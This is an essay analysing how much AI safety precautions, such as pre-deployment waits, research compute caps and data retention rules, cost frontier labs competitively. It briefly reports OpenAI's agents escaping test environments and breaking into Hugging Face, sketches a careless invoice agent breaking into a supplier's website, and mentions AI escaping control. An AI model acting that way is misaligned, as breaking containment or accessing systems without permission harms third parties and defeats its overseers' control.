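Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would slow AI progress. Lifland estimates the delays to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

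| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates all AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI does nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates differ because they are for milestones that come at different times. Superintelligence is the latest of the three, and the delay grows the longer a company keeps up the waits. The two groups may also have used different settings. All these figures are medians or single runs of an uncertain model. For the longer waits, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

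During a wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They always have the AI that they would otherwise have had 14 days earlier, so the wait costs nothing if AI doesn't speed up research and costs more as AI speeds it up further. A rough formula for the total delay is

delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(factor by which AI speeds up research).

If AI eventually makes research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait loses about 14 × 2.3 = 32 days, and a 60-day wait loses about 138. Both figures are within about 15% of Gould and Bostock's results.

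The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a higher figure, 84 days, with simpler arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of Claude before AI escapes control, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. Häggström considers the total hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock also think Amodei's proposals would buy much less than the "extra year or two" he had hoped for. These critics want a longer delay because they think the danger is severe. But a delay as short as they estimate would also not put Anthropic far behind its rivals.

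Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own but wants a wait of two or three months to bind everyone. That suggests it would accept the shorter delay alone but thinks the longer one would set it back too much unless others waited too.

### Slowing research on purpose

A company can also move chips away from capability research for good. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for how long this delays it. Li Gan, an economist, models a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that spends half its compute on capability research finishes this period in 18 months. If it spends a share x instead, it needs T months. With Gan's values filled in,

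2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the company halves its research share from 0.5 to 0.25, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right side is 3.586. Twelve times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586 is 22.1. Halving the research share therefore delays the company by about four months.

The delay is so short for two reasons. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25.5. Gan also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, so a slower company reaches each later stage with more chips than a faster one had at that stage. This reduces the total to 22.1 months. Compute growth shortens the delay only if it doesn't depend on how fast the company's models improve. If customers left for a better model, the company could afford fewer new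 chips and would lose more than four months.

Small cuts cost very little. Reducing the research share from 50% to 46% delays the company by about two weeks over the whole takeoff.

Gan also assumes that each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning a commercial prize against any one rival by about 8%. If three companies arrive together, each has a 33% chance. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait puts a company four weeks behind by roughly this milestone. By my calculation, a company that arrives four weeks late still has a 32% chance, and one that halves its research has about 27%.

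Companies in this model race, even though a few weeks matter little, because the danger is shared. A catastrophe would destroy everyone's business, but each of three companies bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must reduce total risk before a company will accept it. The hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule that slows everyone, and 8.3% for a company racing two others. Of that 8.3%, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from shared hazard and 0.25 from preferring money sooner.

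The contest looks much less dominant when Gan measures the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% when the companies race and 6% under the common rule. If speed no longer helped a company win the prize, the chance would fall to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each company bear all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65%. The order matters because a company that bears only a third of the danger weighs every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as heavily.

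These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The 7.5 points are therefore the value required for the model to explain fast racing, and they don't show how much real companies care about the prize. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%.

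When one company slows down alone in this model, its rivals slow down less than it does, so it bears most of the delay itself. A strict limit would cause much more delay than the precautions companies take now. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. With the exponent of 0.45, a company that cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute would progress at just over half its former speed.

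### Precautions that improve the product

Some precautions make a model more useful, which can make up for the time and compute they take. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, helped develop it in 2017 to teach AI goals that are hard to write down.

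In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The additional training for the full-size version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, relied on the same method. Anthropic found in 2022 that the method lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised those of larger ones. Every major developer soon adopted it, so using it no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

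Reliability is the current equivalent. Companies want to sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and customers can't trust an agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers. Poor control can also delay the developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Parrack compares AI companies to long-distance runners, who may finish sooner if they pace themselves.

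If better containment had prevented even one pause of several weeks, it would have saved more time than Anthropic seems to lose from its six-week training delay. It is hard to say which precautions would have prevented these failures, so this is a reason to expect that some precautions save more time than they take, but not proof. OpenAI stayed near the top despite the lost time, and was one point behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index about a month after it canceled the release.

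Misuse filters are different, because blocking instructions for a weapon doesn't make the model any better for other customers. They are a net burden on the developer, though a small one if the newer figures are typical.

### The total against the gaps between companies

The table adds up rough delays for a company that takes the precautions Anthropic has announced. It leaves out lost sales.

| Precaution | Delay over about a year | Main assumption |
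|---|---|---|
| Compute for filters and other research | 19 days | Larsen and Dean's example budget |
| Moving 100 employees to safety work | 20 days | Teams of 1,000 people |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Lifland's median |
| 14-day wait before research use | 14 days | Lifland's median for automating AI research |

Precautions cause a total delay of about eight weeks a year, roughly how far Anthropic's smaller stock of compute would put it behind OpenAI in that time. A less careful rival would still face some of this delay. If its delay were half as long, it would gain about four weeks a year by being less careful.

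Saving four weeks is enough to decide which of Anthropic and OpenAI is ahead, and perhaps to help Google, which is probably less than two months behind. It isn't enough for Moonshot, about three months behind, or Amazon, nearly six months behind. The second premise is partly right, because skipping precautions does save time. But the time saved is large only compared with the gap between companies that are already nearly level, and a company with much less compute couldn't catch up by being careless.

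A lead in compute can also offset the time spent on precautions. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could give up much of that extra speed for safety and still keep pace.

### When small delays compound

These estimates may understate the value of a few weeks if AI soon does most of the research. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and gives early 2028 as the median date for superintelligence without deliberate slowdowns. The main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic.

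In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, covering the second half of its scale in the last 3 of the 18 months. A rival that is always one month behind the leader trails by about 1% of the scale after the leader's first month, and by about 25% when the leader finishes. A one-month lead that matters little today could by then mean that one company has an AI scientist better than any human while its rival does not.

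If the leader kept that AI to itself, the industry would be much closer to a winner-take-all race, where gaining four weeks can justify a lot of risk.

The same acceleration also makes compute more valuable. If AI did all the research, Anthropic would fall about 17 weeks a year behind OpenAI with the compute each had at the end of 2025. That is far more than the month or so it would lose to a 14-day wait. But a wait of 60 to 90 days could delay it by up to five months, about as much as the compute gap. A developer that skipped such a wait while its rivals observed it might well win.

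The time lost by waiting therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, and that speed-up is still modest. Forecasters infer from METR's figures that it is about 1.7 times, so a 14-day wait loses about one week by the rough formula.

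## Whether releasing early brings a lasting lead

Saving a few weeks on precautions would be worth much more if customers stayed with whichever company reached them first. ChatGPT is the best historical evidence that they do. Google had a capable chatbot before November 2022 but held it back because it might misbehave. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month and gained users, money and the best-known brand in AI.

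### Why Google waited

Google's chatbot ran on LaMDA, a language model that the company had trained for conversation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", PPC Land reported. Google let the public try a limited version in 2022, but Pichai remembered the internal version as "a lot more toxic". The internal version had also received too little reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). OpenAI had already used that method to make InstructGPT.

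Pichai now has a reason to present a late start as a choice, but Google's statements at the time were similar. At a December 2022 staff meeting, he and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, cited the "reputational risk" of a chatbot giving plausible but wrong answers, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean said Google was "moving more conservatively than a small startup". LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, later told Big Technology that the chatbot was held back by fear of bad publicity and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages in 2016.

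OpenAI's rewards came quickly. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT wasn't the only reason Microsoft invested, because The Information had reported in October 2022, before the launch, that the two companies were in advanced talks.

### Anthropic's unreleased model

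Like Google, Anthropic waited. It had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it, because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Claude came out in March 2023, after OpenAI had started the race. According to NDTV, Amodei said in 2026 that the decision to wait was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

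Amodei had earlier compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if they cooperated. A passage from TIME's profile of Anthropic, reposted as *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), describes a market that rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones.

That is a fair description of 2022, but it's hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. It still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*), and it had no partner like Microsoft to pay for serving 100 million people. An early Claude might have drawn more users than Anthropic could serve. Amodei also has an interest in the story, since it shows the company making a sacrifice. He thinks the world "gained a few months" from the delay. It couldn't have gained more, because one company's restraint helps only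 until a competitor releases something similar.

### Google's hurried reply and slow recovery

ChatGPT reportedly set off a "code red" at Google. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. On February 6 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

Two days later, people noticed a mistake in Google's promotional video. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken those in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9%, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They also mention a disappointing company event and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to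 Microsoft, so the wrong answer wasn't the only reason for the fall. Microsoft's demonstration of its new AI search that week also contained errors (Fortune, 2023). Investors seem to have been judging Google's competitive position as much as its accuracy.

Google took more than two years to catch up. Pichai says Gemini 2.5, released in the spring of 2025, convinced outsiders that Google had reached the frontier. Google recovered with resources that few companies have. It designs its own AI chips, which it announced in 2016, and its yearly capital spending has grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. It merged its two AI laboratories in 2023, and the next year it brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left after Google refused to release an earlier chatbot. The Wall Street Journal put the price of that deal at $2.7 billion.

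Google could also use Search, Android phones and the Chrome browser to reach people who hadn't looked for Gemini. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). A smaller company that had waited as long might never have recovered, so this case is stronger evidence that resources matter than that waiting does little harm.

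### Consumers and business customers

OpenAI's early release gave it a much longer lead among consumers than among businesses. The table shows the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of each chatbot's share of visits to generative AI websites. The figures come from Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, PPC Land and 林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
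| May–June 2025 | about 76% | under 9% | 1.6% |
| May 2026 | about 53% | 27–28% | 8.9% |
| October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini shrank from about 67 points to about 25 in a year, then grew again to about 31. Nearly four years after its launch, ChatGPT still gets more than twice as many visits as Gemini. These figures understate Google's position because they leave out phone apps and the AI answers in Google's search engine. In apps, ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

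Monthly user counts make Gemini look closer to ChatGPT than it is. Gemini reached a billion monthly users only ten weeks after ChatGPT, but that count includes anyone who opens the app once in a month. By July ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. Similarweb thinks growth in web visits increasingly reflects the habits of existing users. Habit probably explains much of ChatGPT's lead, since a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails has little reason to compare it with others.

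Users' habits can still change. Gemini's web visits doubled between August and November 2025 while ChatGPT's grew about 1%, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. Claude has grown fastest over the past year, despite Anthropic's late start. xAI has a reputation for light precautions, and its chatbot Grok went from 1.6% of the app market to 15.2% in the year to early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But the research firm Sensor Tower put every chatbot outside the top three below 5% at the end of May. Either the two counts measure different things, or Grok's gain didn't last.

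Businesses switch between AI models more readily than consumers do. A company that builds a product on a developer's model reaches it through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Its engineers can often change models with a few lines of code, though they still have to test the new one. The design company Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better and switched those features to it. OpenAI lost its early lead with business customers in less than three years. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI $2.9 billion, according to figures the companies gave investors.

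### Whether shorter tests were followed by gains

ChatGPT is an example of releasing a product early, but not of cutting safety tests short. The best public evidence of shortened testing is the Financial Times report of April 2025 about OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the testing said it was given less time and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the shorter schedule "reckless". Short tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and Windows Central reported that testers found some of GPT-4's only two months into their work. When Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

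Comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for later models is a little unfair, because OpenAI spent part of the six months adjusting GPT-4, and automated tests can now do in days what used to take weeks. Still, several insiders, who were in a position to know, thought the testing had become less thorough.

OpenAI's position worsened over the following year. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by more than 20 percentage points, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in API revenue. OpenAI might have lost even more ground with longer tests, so this doesn't prove that shortening them was useless. But the clearest example of shorter tests came just before a decline, which is some evidence against the claim that they win customers.

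GPT-4, by contrast, had a long test and then stayed ahead of rivals' models for about a year. The test didn't cause the lead. Armstrong's race model better explains why the two occurred together, since in that model a leader can take more safety precautions when its nearest rival is far behind. OpenAI had a comfortable lead in early 2023 and a very small one in 2025. Its tests seem to have become shorter as rivals caught up, which is consistent with OpenAI adapting to competition.

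Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI has also promised to let outsiders test models during training, but the company had not named a partner or set terms of access when *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) covered the announcement in September. Until it does, it's hard to say whether the weak testing of 2025 was temporary.

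### Restricted releases in 2026

If being first were decisive, the restricted releases of 2026 should have let rivals take customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the most useful example because OpenAI didn't choose the delay. Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that in late June OpenAI could offer the model only to customers the US government had approved. OpenAI released it generally about two weeks later, on July 9, after a Commerce Department review. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks.

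At the time, xAI released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. But ChatGPT's share of web visits rose between May and October, and the combined share of all chatbots outside the top three fell from a little over 10% to under 9%.

OpenAI had more trouble with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI wrote that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of cybersecurity risk that none of its models had reached before. It had also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It began rolling Astra out in early September with the "Critical" rating, according to Fortune (2026). Google did not visibly benefit, since Gemini's share of visits fell from 25.6% in August to 24.2% in October.

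Anthropic did even better while holding back its Mythos model from most people. Claude's share of web visits rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in the month to May 26.

Web visits are a poor measure of the harm from these delays, though. Most people who chat with an AI don't need the strongest model, and the customers who do, such as programmers and security firms, hardly show up in the figures. The government also restricted models from the two companies with the strongest ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither fell far behind the other. These cases suggest that a strong company can keep its ordinary users through a delay of a few weeks, but they are weak evidence about a six-month delay that no rival shares.

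### What a head start is worth

Capital was probably the most lasting thing ChatGPT brought OpenAI. OpenAI spent the money on compute, and at the end of 2025, three years after the launch, it still had more compute than any other developer. Arbel and Tokson point out that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they rest on industrial capacity and know-how that rivals can't easily copy. Compute is the part of AI that most resembles these technologies.

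User data seems to have mattered less. Conversations with hundreds of millions of people should help a company train better models, but Anthropic reached the top of the capability ranking with far fewer users. In late 2025, Claude had tens of millions of individual users, while ChatGPT had 800 million every week. OpenAI was also more famous, but engineers left it for Anthropic far more often than they moved the other way.

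Competitors' imitation erodes whatever lead remains. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A senior Google engineer later argued in an internal memo, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", that neither company had lasting protection from competitors. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) says it is still uncertain how much of the market will go to cheap models that are merely good enough. If most of it does, being first with the strongest model will matter even less.

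### How much risk OpenAI took with ChatGPT

OpenAI did benefit from taking a risk with ChatGPT, but the risk was mostly embarrassment. It had sold access to similar models for two years, so the release added little new capability. It had also trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a precaution that improved the product. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* noted that Altman warned users not to rely on it for anything important. A startup could survive some foolish answers more easily than Google, whose search business depends on people trusting the results.

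When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was also being careful with a more powerful model, GPT-4, and was partway through six months of work on it. A company trying to win by skipping precautions would have released GPT-4 that autumn. OpenAI got the product right by offering a free chat window that anyone could use without instructions. Google had the technology but didn't see, or didn't want to see, how many people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes.

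The strongest argument on the other side is that Anthropic held back its chatbot and lost the consumer market to OpenAI. Anthropic waited because it feared a race more than it feared the chatbot itself. OpenAI went ahead and took that risk for everyone, whether or not it saw it that way. The race came, and OpenAI suffered very little for it. But this is one episode, involving a model whose known dangers were small. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would profit from releasing something like Mythos before its safeguards were ready.

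## What business customers reward

Businesses can change AI suppliers fairly easily, so if they preferred careful developers, those that skipped precautions would lose sales. That would seriously weaken the argument that the least cautious company wins. A careful developer may be one that makes reliable products or one that takes precautions to protect outsiders, and buyers have much better reasons to pay for reliability. Anthropic has a reputation for caution and sells very well to businesses, but this doesn't show that they reward precautions that protect outsiders.

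### Reliability and precautions

A reliable model does the task, doesn't fake its results or leak the customer's data, and stays available. Customers soon notice an unreliable model because they lose work or money. Precautions against harm to outsiders protect people who may never deal with the customer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. A customer can hardly tell whether the developer tested for that danger for three days or three weeks, and gains almost nothing from the longer test.

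Suppose a freight company has an AI agent check its invoices overnight. If the developer has trained the agent to stay within the systems it has permission to use, this protects the freight company's records as well as other people's computers, so the precaution also makes the agent more reliable. But the same precaution can make the agent look less reliable to the customer. If the agent needs a document from a supplier's website and can't log in, a careful agent would stop and leave the job undone, while a careless one might break in and finish the invoices by morning.

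Suppose an AI developer monitors its traffic for people planning cyberattacks. Each year, the monitoring adds $10,000 to the bills of each of 1,000 customers and prevents $50 million of damage, five times what it costs. But nearly all the damage would have fallen on others, so each customer would save money by moving to a developer that doesn't monitor. Even a company that fears such attacks can't protect itself by buying from the careful developer, because attackers can use another developer's model.

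In the race model by Han and colleagues, playing safe is worthwhile only if unsafe players are caught about half the time. Buyers probably notice unreliability at least that often, but they very rarely notice a missing precaution.

CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more risk-averse than consumers, which could push developers toward safety. That is plausible for risks the buyers bear themselves. But CNAS also points out that developers can use their models internally instead of selling them. In that case, no customer can reward a precaution such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its own research.

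### Who buys from whom

Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, publishes the most widely cited figures on business customers. It tracks the share of American firms on its platform that paid each developer each month. Anthropic led OpenAI by about 41% to 39% in May 2026 and by about 44% to 40% in July. OpenAI then grew faster for a while, and *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported in August that Fable 5 had sold less well than expected. By October, Anthropic led by 44.8% to 40.6%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

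Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 firms but leans toward technology companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares it with a US Census Bureau survey that represents businesses of all kinds. Ramp found that 55.9% of its firms paid for AI in September, while 19.8% of firms in the Census Bureau survey had used AI in the two weeks to May 3. The dates and questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI. Ramp's index also leaves out free tools such as Google's Gemini, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

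Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses, which would be about 850 firms in a sample of Ramp's size, account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of these firms are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Their engineering teams are the main users, and engineers accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

In an August survey by the news site VentureBeat, 162 AI buyers at organizations with at least 100 employees named their main platform for running agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI got 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. The respondents volunteered, and most came from mid-sized companies outside technology. Microsoft had led in the spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July. Companies don't rebuild their systems every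 month, so most of these swings must come from changes in who answered.

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on access to models through APIs at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a reason to choose measures on which Anthropic does well.

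| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian, October | Firms that paid the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | Ramp's own customers, many in technology |
| Marshall, August | Firms that name it as their main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 162 volunteers, mostly outside technology |
| Menlo Ventures, November | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | Investor in Anthropic |

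These sources probably disagree because they cover different buyers. Anthropic seems strongest among the technology companies that spend the most, and OpenAI among ordinary mid-sized companies. Neither pattern shows that anyone chose a supplier for its precautions.

### Why buyers choose and switch

The timing of Anthropic's growth is better evidence about buyers' reasons. In Ramp's series, Anthropic's customer base grew steadily from 2024 and then much faster in early 2026. The company had been known for caution since its founding in 2021, so its reputation can't easily explain a sudden jump five years later. Its models, however, had just improved. Menlo Ventures, which summarizes the market as "money follows capability", treats the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point after which agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

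Buyers also moved quickly when a rival's model improved. In Ramp's data, spending on GPT-6 Astra passed spending on Anthropic's Fable in September, soon after OpenAI released Astra with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to the models they choose, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7 for the first time since February 2024. Astra's rating describes how dangerous the model could be, not how carelessly OpenAI handled it, but it evidently didn't deter many customers.

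xAI's growth is a more direct test, because of its reputation for light precautions. Kharazian found that 6.3% of Ramp's firms paid the company in October, up 2.2 points in a month, and thinks it could be the next Anthropic. He credits its coding product, a popular agent and a large supply of compute. Its share is still only a seventh of Anthropic's, so buyers haven't rewarded light precautions either. They seem to have paid little attention to xAI until it had products they wanted.

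Few surveys ask buyers directly why they switch. In 2024 Menlo Ventures asked 600 IT decision-makers at American companies. They most often cited "security and safety" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). This is only weak evidence that customers reward careful developers, because the answers are so close together that their order means little, and "security and safety" combines two different concerns. A bank could choose it out of worry about its customers' records or about bioweapons, and the first worry is surely much more common.

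In a smaller Menlo survey in mid-2025, only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Most companies apparently don't change supplier unless a rival is clearly better.

VentureBeat asked what worries companies when a model developer also controls the system that coordinates their agents. The most common answer, from 28%, was that they couldn't freely combine different models and tools. Being locked in to one supplier came fourth, at 16%. Price matters too. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which gives OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

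Cheaper models may become more attractive as AI spreads beyond engineering. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp classified in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects such work to go to fast, cheap models. The average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. Open-weight models already account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending, according to Menlo. A buyer who wants a cheap, adequate model has no obvious reason to check how its developer tests for rare dangers.

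### The 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a precaution that many of its customers noticed. Until then, companies with sensitive data could arrange for zero data retention, so Anthropic didn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. From June 9 it would keep everything that went through its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. According to Anthropic, it also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

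Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company wanted the data. A serious attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. One account might ask for a tool that finds a certain security flaw, another for a script that copies files quietly, and a third for a convincing email to an employee. A filter that judges each request separately and then deletes it could let all three through. Anthropic also wanted to detect thieves using a customer's stolen login. That would help the customer, but the rule mostly benefited potential victims elsewhere.

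Business customers bore the burden of letting another company hold their data. A bank that does this may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Strict rules govern who may read law firms' privileged documents and drug companies' confidential safety reports. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant's company works closely with Anthropic, so this probably isn't a rival's exaggeration.

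OpenAI saw an opportunity and promised on August 19, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It noted that some recent deployments had required customers to let their supplier keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. OpenAI also previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while the content stays encrypted or on the customer's own servers. OpenAI's staff would see only a short signal showing the type and severity of the problem.

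Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule on September 1, twelve weeks after it took effect. It announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep the data on their own servers.

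Anthropic kept most of the precaution. Its automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to carry out cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or use stolen logins. But the warnings now go to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. That should work well when the attacker is a thief or a dishonest employee, but badly if the customer is itself the attacker, such as a shell company set up by criminals. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic checks who is eligible.

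It is hard to say how many sales Anthropic lost because of the data retention rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, but also mentions that people disliked several Opus models, that Astra was impressive, and that demand may dip in summer. The share of Ramp's firms paying Anthropic stayed at about 44% from July to September, so few customers left entirely, but those who stayed may well have spent less on Fable than they would have otherwise.

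Competition led Anthropic to weaken a precaution and probably led OpenAI to strengthen one. OpenAI used Anthropic's 30-day rule as a sales argument, and Anthropic, the more careful company, relaxed the rule within three months. But OpenAI also strengthened its own monitoring, because its older zero-retention system judged each request separately. The two companies ended up with similar designs that burden customers much less than the 30-day rule did.

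### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense objected to a different precaution, Anthropic's limits on what customers may do with Claude. Amodei refused to give way because he feared that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government told federal agencies to cut ties with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also told military contractors they couldn't do even unrelated business with Anthropic.

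Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different procurement law. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

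On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

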